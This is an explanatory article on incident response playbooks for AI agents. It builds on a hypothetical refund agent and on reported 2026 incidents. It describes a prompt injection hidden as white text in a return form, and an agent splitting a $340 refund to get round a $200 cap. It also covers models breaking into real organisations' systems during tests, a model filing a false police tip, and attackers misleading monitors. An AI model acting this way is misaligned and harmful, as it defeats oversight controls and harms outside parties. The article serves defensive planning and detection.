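# Incident response playbooks for AI agents: detection, containment and finding the cause

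## AI agents, incidents and playbooks

An incident response playbook is a set of steps prepared for people to follow when a computer system fails or is attacked. Companies keep playbooks for events such as a ransomware infection or a stolen password, and those that run AI agents now need them for the agents too. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model's output can call tools and act on other systems, for example by searching a database, sending an email or paying out money. When an agent does something harmful or unauthorised, someone has to notice, stop the harm and then work out why it happened. The cause may be the version of the model, the text it received, a key or token that gave it access to other systems, or a combination of these.

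### The parts of an agent

An online shop that sells kitchen goods might run a customer-service agent that answers customers by email and chat, looks up their orders and can issue refunds.

The agent uses a language model that the shop rents from an AI company. Training has fixed the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Each fixed set of weights is a *model version*, which the AI company labels with a dated identifier. The company also offers an alias, "latest", which it can point at a newer version without any change to the shop's code. The *serving stack* is the hardware and software on which the company runs the model.

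A model produces only text. The *harness*, the software around the model, does everything else. It assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls it finds in the output and enforces limits. In this case the shop's engineers wrote the harness, and one of its limits is a $200 cap on any single refund. The harness rejects any larger refund and passes the case to a member of staff.

The model's *context* is everything it reads at one step. It opens with the *system prompt*, which gives the shop's standing instructions to be polite and to refund goods only if they arrived damaged or the customer has sent them back, and only within 30 days of delivery. The rest of the context consists of the customer's messages, any documents the harness has retrieved, notes saved from earlier conversations, and the results of tool calls.

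The agent has four *tools*: order look-up, a search of the returns policy, email and refunds. The order database and the payment system accept the harness's requests because each request carries a *credential*, a key or token that lets whoever holds it act on the system. A credential's *scope* is the set of actions and data it permits. This shop's payments token has a wide scope, allowing refunds of any size on any order. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to catalogue all their credentials before anything goes wrong, including the service accounts and delegation tokens that let one piece of software act for another.

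In a normal run, a customer writes that her $60 kettle arrived cracked. The harness gives the model the system prompt and her message, and the model outputs a call to the order look-up. The harness runs the call, which shows that the kettle was delivered nine days ago, and adds the result to the context. On the next turn of the loop, the model outputs a refund call for $60. The harness checks the amount against its cap and sends the request, with the token attached, to the payment system, which checks the token and pays. The model then writes the customer a reply. The time-ordered record of these steps is the run's *trace*.

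The shop limits how the model can pay out money in several ways, some much stronger than others. The 30-day rule is a sentence in the system prompt. The model will usually follow it, but nothing blocks the payment when it does not. The cap is code, so it applies to each refund whatever the model outputs, but it does not prevent a second refund on the same order. A narrower token scope would restrict anyone who holds the token, including a thief, but the shop set the scope too wide.

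The whole context reaches the model as text, with a customer's email beside the shop's own instructions, and the model can treat a sentence in the email as an instruction. *Prompt injection* is text that someone without authority places in the context and that the model treats as an instruction.

### The response cycle and the contents of a playbook

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on handling computer incidents since 1991, and under the number SP 800-61 since 2004, according to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026). The 2012 edition described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. This suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and teams usually closed them within a day or two. The third revision, *Incident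 Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced the cycle with six functions because incidents are now frequent and recovery can take weeks or months.

Three of the functions are preparation. Under Govern, the shop decides who may switch off the refund agent. Under Identify, it lists the agent's tools and tokens and their risks, and under Protect it sets safeguards such as the cap. The response consists of Detect (someone notices an odd run of refunds), Respond (the team stops the refunds and investigates) and Recover (the shop restores the service and corrects its books). What NIST calls Improvement connects all six, so the shop can learn something on the first afternoon and change a safeguard that day instead of waiting for a closing review.

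Nelson and colleagues deliberately left out the detailed steps, which change too often and vary too much between organisations for one fixed publication. Those steps belong in playbooks, which give people concrete tasks for a particular scenario. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, proposes six parts for each AI incident playbook. The shop might fill them in as follows.

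| Part | What CoSAI asks for | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Incident type | A clear description of the incident | The agent pays refunds that the returns policy does not allow |
| Detection | Monitoring alerts and reporting channels | An alert when hourly refunds pass three times the usual figure; a mailbox for finance staff and customers |
| Triage and severity | Criteria for severity, and whom to notify | Sum paid out, number of orders, whether payments continue; the engineer on call and the head of finance |
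| Containment | A checklist of immediate actions | Revoke the payments token, switch off the refund tool, leave order look-up running |
| Eradication and recovery | Technical steps to resolve the issue and restore the system | Find and remove the cause, correct the accounts, test, issue a narrower token |
| Communication | Pre-approved templates for people inside and outside | Notices to staff, customers, the payment company and the AI company |

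Someone also needs the authority to carry out the step in the fourth row. In CoSAI's example division of work, an engineer takes the model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, and lawyers advise. If a shop settles this in advance, its staff won't have to argue about it while refunds are still going out.

CoSAI deliberately places the search for the root cause in the fifth part, after containment, so that the team stops the harm before it knows the reason. A root cause is a correctable condition whose removal would have prevented the incident or made it much less likely. CoSAI tells investigators to look for it in data, model, infrastructure and policy. The list has no separate heading for prompts or credentials, although CoSAI includes replacing keys and tokens among the repairs. This is a gap for agents, because a one-line change to a system prompt or a token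 that grants too much access can be the whole explanation.

### Where a conventional playbook falls short

On 14 May 2026 NIST held a workshop on incidents involving AI, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. It published the resulting report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), on 2 November as Internal Report 8621. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for artificial intelligence under an executive order, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. NIST concluded that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete when applied to SI", as quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This conclusion is based on practitioners' judgment rather than measurement, but readers can check the reasons for it against the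 refund agent.

An agent's output can vary between runs because software usually picks each next piece of the model's text by a weighted random draw. The same context can lead to a correct refund in one run and a wrong one in the next. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants said this makes incidents hard to reproduce. An engineer who repeats the steps and sees no fault may therefore learn very little, though the same test would be informative with ordinary software. If the fault appears in one run out of fifty, ten repeats will all come out clean about 82% of the time (0.98^10).

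Isolating one machine from the network, a standard first step when a computer is infected, may not stop the agent either. Suppose the shop isolates the server running the harness. A second copy of the harness, started to handle the weekend rush, keeps running, and the payments token still works for anyone who has a copy. Participants in the workshop made the same point about agents that reach many tools and services. They said that containment by permission and the revocation of credentials need more work, and warned that an agent's failure may unfold faster than people can react.

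An incident may also have no intruder. The refund agent can overpay even when no password has been stolen and no server has been compromised. Nelson and colleagues give seven examples of a cybersecurity incident, and all of them involve an attacker. CoSAI's list of incident types is broader and includes model drift and harmful output, yet all six playbooks in its sample library deal with attacks, such as poisoned training data, prompt injection and abuse of cloud credentials. A responder trained on such material looks for a break-in. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for the US intelligence agencies, lists both intentional AI failures and unintentional ones, such as unauthorised decisions and user error. Its slides refer to cases without an attacker in a 2021 analysis of 169 incidents.

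Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) raises a related worry that frameworks like SP 800-61 do not deal adequately with systems whose reasons for a decision nobody can observe. A team that cannot tell how far the incident extends may then suspend far more than it needs to. At the shop, that would mean closing customer service when revoking one token would have been enough.

NIST plans to update SP 800-61, with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. MeriTalk notes that the road map sets no deadlines. Companies will have to write the missing steps themselves for some time. The sequence of prepare, detect, respond and recover seems sound enough for agents, but there are problems with the individual steps and with deciding which events should trigger them.

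### What counts as an incident

Nelson and colleagues define an *event* as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a customer's login. An *adverse event* is one with a negative consequence, whatever its cause. Further analysis is needed to determine whether an adverse cybersecurity event is an incident.

They take their definition of *incident* from US statute (44 U.S.C. § 3552). An occurrence is an incident if it actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. It is also an incident if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, a security policy, a security procedure or an acceptable use policy. Neither test requires an attacker, so the definition is broader than the seven examples suggest.

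In a 2024 paper, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an *AI incident* as any event, or chain of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses the term *AI hazard* when such harm could plausibly follow but has not.

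A third definition dates from 16 October 2026, when NIST published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) introduces the *control incident*, and its definition has several conditions:

- One or more agents take significant actions.
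- The actions are uninstructed: neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take them.
- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures, explicit or implicit.
- The operator imposed those measures to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

A control incident does not require harm to an outside party, and the actions may occur during development, evaluation or use. A *near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. The agencies set no threshold for "significant" and list severity scores as future work.

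The agencies also distinguish the new term from the statutory one. A cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information, while a control incident originates with the AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being directed to. A control incident can also fall outside cybersecurity, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and the exploitation of a weakness introduced by human error.

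### Why an injected agent counts as "instructed"

Under the agencies' definition, an action can be "instructed" even if the instruction came from an attacker. If the attacker hides a command in an email and the refund agent carries it out, the payment counts as instructed, even though the shop did not request it. According to a footnote, actions resulting from prompt injection or from a deliberately backdoored model (one with hidden behaviour that someone planted) count as instructed, so the agencies do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

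The footnote gives no further reason, but the distinction between source and target supplies one. An injected agent is the target of an attack, and existing law on cybersecurity incidents already covers attacks. The new category covers an agent that departs from its task without anyone instructing it to, which that law was not written for. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, writing in the National Law Review, also read the category as depending on whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The two kinds of event also need different repairs. After an injection, the organization needs to control what reaches the agent's context and what a misled agent can do. After an uninstructed action, it needs to examine the model and the task it assigned.

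The words "primary cause" are also open to interpretation. Suppose an injected line asks for one refund, and the agent issues it but then deletes the entry that would have alerted the finance team. Because the injected line never mentioned the deletion, the deletion looks like a separate control incident.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the definition and the intended audience both leave out the people most exposed. He says four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions in training or evaluation between July and October 2026, and that about half of these cases reached an outside party. None of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also considers injection a blind spot, because a company that only uses an agent may well encounter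 it.

His figures are partly his own tally, and his company sells security services. But the agencies' wording supports his point about the audience. They address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents and add only that the practices "may also apply to deployers". CISA narrowed the audience further, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, by emphasising agents before deployment and other systems closed to the public. The agencies say developers should notify victims, but they give no steps for victims to follow.

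The objection is weaker for prompt injection. An agent that pays out the shop's money because of an injection falls under the statutory definition, so SP 800-61 applies in full. But the shop then has no single document that covers both kinds of event. This matters most in the first hour, when nobody yet knows which kind has occurred.

### Three cases

A customer emails the shop a return form with a line of white text on a white background. According to this line, the returns policy has changed and every order on the account now qualifies for a refund without a return. The model treats the line as an instruction, and the agent pays eleven refunds, each below $200. This is an incident under the statute because the payments had no lawful authority and falsified the shop's records. It also meets the OECD's definition if lost money counts as harm to property. It is not a control incident, because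 the instruction came from an adversarial source.

In another conversation, a customer with a damaged mixer asks for her $340 back. The harness rejects the refund because it exceeds the cap. Nobody suggests a way round the cap, but the model outputs two refund calls of $170 each, and both go through. The agent has used a weakness in the shop's own code to defeat a control meant to ensure that humans handle large refunds. That makes this a control incident, provided that $340 is "significant". If a check on the order's total had blocked both payments, it would have been a near-miss. It is less certain whether the statute applies. The agent had a valid token and general permission to pay refunds, so a lawyer would probably turn to the second branch and ask whether the cap appears in a security or acceptable use policy. Under the OECD definition, it is hard to point to any harm if the shop really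 owed the customer $340.

In the last case, a thief finds the payments token in a log file that a contractor left on a public server. She uses it from her own computer to send the payment system a refund request for $4,000. The system pays because the token's scope sets no limit on refunds and only the harness enforces the cap. The statute clearly covers this case. The case cannot be a control incident, since no model ran and no agent acted, and it is doubtful that an AI system was in "use" in the OECD's sense.

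| Case | US statute | OECD | Control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in a return form | Yes | Yes, if lost money is harm to property | No |
| Refund split to pass the cap | Depends on the shop's written policies | Doubtful if the shop owed the money | Yes, if significant |
| Thief with the agent's token | Yes | Doubtful | No |

All three cases look much alike in the payment system because each involves refunds that were made with the agent's token and should not have gone out. The shop can't tell whether one of them is a control incident until it knows who or what directed the payment, which it will learn only at the end of the investigation. A playbook that starts "when a control incident occurs" would therefore start too late.

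The trigger has to be something staff can see and broader than any of the official definitions. For an agent playbook, an *incident* is therefore an event in which an agent, or anyone acting with its credentials, does something that harms someone or that its operator has not authorised, whatever the cause. Once the evidence is in, the narrower labels can help staff choose a repair and work out which authorities to tell.

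### When a classification starts a clock

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes two activities that companies often treat as one. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about an event that meets a legal test. The October practices include both. According to the National Law Review's summary, organisations following them should notify affected parties, meet any legal reporting duties, and then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA.

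No deadline attaches to the label "control incident" itself. The binding deadlines come from statutes, and each statute has its own test.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. An incident is serious if it causes grave harm to health, property or the environment, seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaches laws that protect fundamental rights. The limit is 10 days if someone dies, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or such an infrastructure disruption. In practice these deadlines will matter only once the high-risk rules apply, which the EU has postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose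 models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for developers of frontier models. The Vanguard USA reports that a US Senate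 bill would impose the same limit on large AI suppliers to the Pentagon.

All these clocks start only when someone becomes aware of the event, which can take a long time. The TechRadar article cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police in Philadelphia and that went undetected for 72 days.

The kitchen shop would probably not have to report the incident under any of the AI laws, because it did not develop the model and a refund agent is not among the EU's high-risk uses. If it sells to customers in Europe, it could still have to report under the older General Data Protection Regulation, which gives a company 72 hours to notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. This requirement could apply if a thief used a stolen token to read customers' orders, whether or not an AI model was involved.

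## Detecting an incident

The three bad refunds at the kitchen shop leave evidence in different places. The agent's trace contains the hidden instruction from the return form. For the split refund, the harness has a record of rejecting the $340 request shortly before two smaller ones went through. The thief's $4,000 refund appears in neither place, since she never used the agent. If the shop's staff read only traces, they would not learn of the theft until someone checked the accounts.

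### What each source of signals shows

| Source | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | The text the model read and the tool calls that followed | Anything done outside the run, and some real effects of the calls |
| Harness | Calls it ran, calls it rejected, limits reached | Misuse that stays within the limits |
| Host (the machine that runs the harness) | Programs started, files opened or changed | Improper requests through an approved tool |
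| Network | Addresses contacted, times, amounts of data | Usually the content, because of encryption |
| Identity provider (the service that issues and checks credentials) | Which identity obtained a token, when and from where | What the holder then did, and why |
| System acted on | Payments made, records read, forms received | The reason, and often whether an agent or a person sent the request |
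| Users and outsiders | Harm that no internal alert covers | Anything nobody notices or reports |

The server that runs the refund agent would look healthy in all three cases. SC Media explains that conventional security alerts respond to volume, speed and known attack patterns, while an agent can exceed its task with every system measurement in the normal range. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop thought identity monitoring could also miss prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions. They wanted companies to record activity in the "reasoning layer" as well.

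Most production systems do not expose a model's internal reasoning, SC Media notes, and nobody has verified how closely the summaries some offer match the actual computation. But the context and tool calls are available today, and they are enough to find the white text in the return form. SC Media advises companies to send these records to the security tools they already use, because staff tend not to watch a separate console for agents.

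In practices published in October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA ask operators to monitor four layers: model, harness, host and network. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar objects that this list omits identity, meaning the tokens, access grants and service accounts through which a deployed agent acts. The example of the stolen payments token supports his objection, because the thief's refund leaves no trace in any of the four layers at the shop.

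Identity logs would be less useful to the AI developers whom the agencies mainly address, because others hold some of the relevant logs. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how the model Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a local government's property map and used them to query the map's server. The local government would hold any log of those tokens.

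### When the trace is missing or wrong

A company that rents a hosted agent may be unable to read its trace because the vendor holds it. But the company has the logs of its own payment system, databases and cloud accounts. A TechRadar columnist points out that an AI developer can see which calls an agent made, but only the business that receives them can see what they did.

A trace can also be misleadingly incomplete. Suppose the payment system pays out $60 for the cracked kettle but its reply gets lost. The harness records an error and retries the request, so the customer receives $120. The trace contains one failed refund and one successful one, while the payment log contains two payments.

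In a more serious example, from April 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during Anthropic's security tests. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, the prompt wrongly described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, and Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Anyone who read the traces with the same belief would have seen a test going to plan. The organisations could have found the intrusions by reading their own server logs, but Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reported that two of the three had not noticed.

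An agent with access to its own logs could alter them, so the October practices tell operators to keep monitoring processes and records out of agents' reach. The system an agent acts on also writes its own log, which is harder to tamper with because the agent usually can't access it.

The shop can use this advantage by matching the two records every night. Each payment should match a refund call in a trace, and each successful call should match one payment. The thief's $4,000 would show up the next morning as a payment with no matching call, and the double refund for the kettle as two payments for one successful call. The comparison would miss the eleven refunds that the hidden text caused, because each has a matching call.

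### Rules, baselines, monitors and canaries

The simplest detection method is a rule that compares each action with what the task allows. SC Media offers a sample that raises an alarm if any one of four conditions holds:

- The credential comes from an unexpected environment.
- The agent calls a tool that is not on the list for its task.
- Its output exceeds the historical average by more than three standard deviations.
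- It makes more calls to other systems than its delegated limit.

First, someone has to write down which tools each agent may use and what its limits are. SC Media acknowledges that most organisations have no such register and suggests starting with a manual list of the agents involved in high-consequence work.

A rule catches only the actions its author thought to prohibit. In July 2026, Anthropic had one of its cheaper models, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form and claimed to have seen someone near the scene. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the model's instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not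 mention forms. A rule copied from these instructions would probably have let the tip through.

A *baseline* is a record of normal activity against which software compares each new hour or run. The shop's playbook uses one to trigger an alert when hourly refunds exceed three times the usual number. If the usual number is six, the threshold is 18, so the eleven refunds from the hidden instruction don't trigger an alert because they bring the hour's total only to 17. A baseline for each customer account would catch them easily. The thief's single payment also barely changes the count, but it would stand out against a baseline of payment amounts. Legitimate changes, such as the increase in returns after Christmas, can cause false alerts, and a fault present since the agent's first day is recorded as normal.

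A second model, called a *monitor*, can read the trace and check whether the actions fit the task. Unlike rules and baselines, a monitor can respond to meaning. For example, the Philadelphia tip referred to someone "matching the description", but the page described no suspect. A monitor could plausibly have flagged the mismatch.

A monitor's speed matters as much as its accuracy. If the shop's monitor reads traces overnight, the money will be gone by the time it raises an alarm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes a classifier that works during the run. It looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags one, it stops the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

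The monitor reads the same text that misled the agent, so an attacker can write text to mislead both. For example, the attacker might add to the white text in the return form that the finance team has already approved the refunds. The agencies therefore tell operators to treat the output under review as a possible attack on the monitor, and to test monitors with attacks by people and by AI systems. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Connor Tabarrok of the evaluation company Equistamp gives the same warning and adds that monitoring is getting harder as models advance. Monitors can also stop working, and The Vanguard USA reports that the October practices call for a shutdown policy that covers monitor outages and tampering.

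A *canary* is a decoy that no legitimate run should touch, such as a fake customer record or a token that opens nothing. The agencies suggest using canaries to detect agents that have gained access beyond their intended bounds. The shop could write a decoy token into the same logs as the real one, so a thief who tried every token she found would set off an alarm. False alarms should be rare, although an agent that searches all orders might retrieve a fake one during legitimate work. Canaries don't detect misuse of a permitted tool, so none of the refunds that the agent itself paid would have triggered one.

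### The base-rate problem

Suppose a large company has 100,000 agent runs a day, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor that catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The monitor catches 9 of the 10 harmful runs, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 112 is for a harmful run. If a person needs five minutes to review each alert, the company needs more than ten people working eight-hour days to review them all.

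In general, if *p* is the share of runs that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Half of all alerts are true when *f* is about equal to *pd*, which in this example is 0.009%, or 9 false alarms in 100,000 harmless runs. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would add one true alert a day but remove none of the 1,000 false ones, so reducing false alarms would help more.

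One way to filter out false alerts is to pass every alert to a second check with the same error rates. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it keeps about 8 of the 9 true alerts and only 10 of the 1,000 false ones. That assumption is optimistic, because two similar models are likely to flag the same unusual but legitimate refund. If the second check wrongly confirms 20% of the false alerts instead of 1%, 200 remain. A check that uses different evidence, such as the payment log, is more likely to make different mistakes.

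The company can also use a narrower rule, such as one that fires only when the refunds on a single order total more than the cap. Suppose this rule catches 60% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless ones.

| Arrangement | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| With a second check, independent errors | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
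| With a second check that confirms 20% of false alerts | 8.1 | 200 | 4% |
| Narrower rule alone | 6 | 10 | 38% |

The narrow rule misses four harmful runs a day, while the broad monitor misses one. SC Media describes the same trade-off, in which narrow rules miss new kinds of failure and broad ones exhaust the people who read the alerts. A company can run both. The narrow rule can block payments automatically, since it inconveniences only about ten innocent customers a day, while the broad monitor's alerts go through the second check before anyone reads them.

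The assumed rate of 10 in 100,000 is plausible. Anthropic's monitoring of its Claude Mythos Preview model found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, or fewer than 10 in 100,000, according to hugobowne's summary of the company's figures in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. The comparison is loose because a completion is a single output and a run can contain many, and because the figure excludes any attempts the monitoring missed. The summary gives a rate below 0.0002% for unauthorised data transfers. If that were the rate per run, the monitor in the example would produce more than 5,000 false alerts for every true one.

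Anthropic has also published a detection result for the tooling it built after finding the episodes it disclosed in October. The tooling blocked every one of those episodes in testing, according to a Russian-language news report, *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). The report gives no false-alarm rate, so readers can't work out how many alerts would be true. The perfect score is also weaker evidence than the same score on new episodes would be, because Anthropic built the tooling with these episodes in view. Even a perfect score on twenty new episodes would be compatible with a miss rate of about 14%, since a tool with that miss rate would block all twenty roughly 5% of the time (0.86^20).

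Searches of old records can also produce large numbers of false alarms. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts that it believed involved internet access, and found the three break-ins. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that a wider search then found a fourth, from January 2026. That search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would have produced 4.8 million false alerts. Filtering the transcripts first makes such a search practical, but the filter can exclude a real incident.

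### How long detection took in 2026

Three intervals separate a harmful act from when the affected party hears of it. Time to detect ends when someone recognises that something went wrong, time to attribute ends when they know which agent did it, and time to notify ends when they tell the people affected. A developer that finds the act in its own transcripts detects and attributes it at the same time, but an affected party that finds an odd entry in a log may not know where it came from.

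OpenAI's intrusion into an Australian government site is the best documented case. An internal agent researching medical spending broke into the Medicare statistics portal between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time, which was still 18 June in the United States. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from documents the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past runs, and emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, at 2.42 am on 10 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) also dates the discovery to August and the email to 10 September. The email came just under 83 days after the intrusion. The widely quoted figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email.

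According to the Philadelphia police department's statement, whose dates are repeated in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the model submitted the false tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic says it told them on 8 October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a hostile article that gives both versions. The police say they met the company on the 8th, which may explain the difference. A White House statement quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* also puts the discovery in late September.

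The police website had received the tip on the first night, but a spam filter kept the false lead from reaching investigators. The filter did not reveal an incident. The tip's name and contact fields were blank, and the police did not know an AI model was involved until Anthropic told them.

Much less is public about Google's test. According to Freedom Bunker, Google's Gemini model broke into three real companies in May during a security exercise run by a third party, and the public learned of it on 18 September after the Wall Street Journal contacted Google. TechRadar's columnist also says Google took roughly four months to confirm the breach. Neither press account cites a statement by Google on when it discovered the break-ins or told the companies. The 110 to 140 days between the test and the news are therefore a delay in public disclosure, and Google may have detected the break-ins much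 sooner.

The earliest of the three Anthropic break-ins found in July went undetected for roughly three months by Anthropic's own account, members of Congress write in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar. They write that the company began its review on 23 July. According to Freedom Bunker's timeline, the affected organisations learned of the break-ins on 27 July.

| Case | Act | Developer detected it | Affected party told | Time to detect | From detection to notice |
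|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | At most 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 or 8 October | 72 days | 9 or 10 days |
| Security test (Google) | May | Unknown | Unknown; public on 18 September | Unknown | Unknown |
| First July-disclosed break-in (Anthropic) | April | After 23 July | 27 July | About 3 months | At most 4 days |

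In the cases with known dates, detection took longer than notification. Developers found the incidents when they decided to review old runs, which OpenAI and Anthropic both began doing after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The detection times therefore mostly reflect how long transcripts went unread, and are poor evidence of how fast a live monitor would have been. They also come only from incidents that developers found and disclosed, all in internal or test use. Companies that deploy agents built by others may detect incidents faster or slower.

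Delays this long can also lead to lost evidence. According to the TechRadar column, many companies delete logs after 90 days. With that setting, Services Australia would have had six days left before losing the relevant logs when its staff first read OpenAI's email, and the organisation that Claude broke into in January would have had no relevant logs left. The shop should keep its payment and token logs for at least a year, which costs little for records of this size.

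Notification also depends on the recipient reading the message promptly. Services Australia checked its public inbox once a day, and its staff first saw the email at 2.12 pm on 11 September, more than 35 hours after it arrived. They began to validate the report the following Monday, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. On 9 October US officials said that they now required AI companies to notify affected parties, but a notice sent to the shop's reporting mailbox on a Friday night won't help before Monday unless someone checks the mailbox at weekends.

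## Containing an incident and restarting safely

Once someone at the shop has read the alert, the shop has to start with *containment*, which means stopping further harm while the cause is still unknown. Repair comes later and removes the cause, so that the agent can run again without the harm coming back. If the shop switches off the refund tool, the agent can't pay any more bad refunds, whatever led to them. But the fault remains, and the bad refunds could start again as soon as the tool is switched back on.

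Some actions contain an incident and also remove part of its cause. Revoking the stolen payments token stops the thief and makes the leaked copy useless to anyone else who finds it, but the contractor's log file is still on a public server. If the harness writes the replacement token to the same log, someone could steal that one too.

Microsoft describes three stages in its response to AI incidents. Within the first hour, staff block known bad inputs, apply filters or restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for the wider pattern and extend the blocks to related cases, largely by automation. Last, they fix the problem at its source, which may take much longer. The investigation runs alongside all three stages. Microsoft warns against relying on the early blocks permanently, because attackers adapt. If the shop filtered out the exact wording of the white text, a new return form could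 carry the same instruction in other words.

### What each measure stops

Responders act before they know the cause, so they need to know which causes each measure would deal with. The table lists the measures, starting with those that interrupt the least work, and shows how each would apply to the shop's three cases.

| Measure | Hidden instruction in a return form | Refund split to pass the cap | Thief with the token | Cost to the shop |
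|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one run | In that run only | In that run only | No effect | One customer waits |
| Disable the refund tool | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | Staff pay refunds by hand |
| Require approval of each refund | If the reviewer checks the order | If the reviewer sees both refunds | No effect | A few minutes of staff time per refund |
| Revoke the payments token | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Every program that uses the token stops paying |
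| Block the harness's outside connections | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | The agent loses its rented model |
| Return to an earlier model or prompt | Probably no effect | Only if a recent change introduced the fault | No effect | Lost improvements; other programs may break |
| Pause similar agents | In every agent paused | In every agent paused | No effect | Several services stop |
| Shut the whole service | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | No automated customer service |

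A pause affects only the conversation that triggered the alert, so a second form with the same white text would cause the same trouble in another run. Killing the run is riskier than pausing it. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, warns that killing an agent corrupts the state of the systems that depend on it. At the shop, the harness might send a refund and stop before recording it, and a later run would pay the customer again. Pausing between steps avoids this.

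Disabling a tool takes effect in every run at once. It is less reliable if the agent can also run code or browse the web, because the agent may find another way to reach the payment system, much as it got around the cap by splitting a refund.

How well human approval works depends on what the reviewer can see. A reviewer who reads only the return form won't notice white text, but one who opens the order will see that nothing was returned. At six refunds an hour and five minutes each, approval takes up half of one person's time, but a company with thousands of refunds an hour couldn't keep this up for a day.

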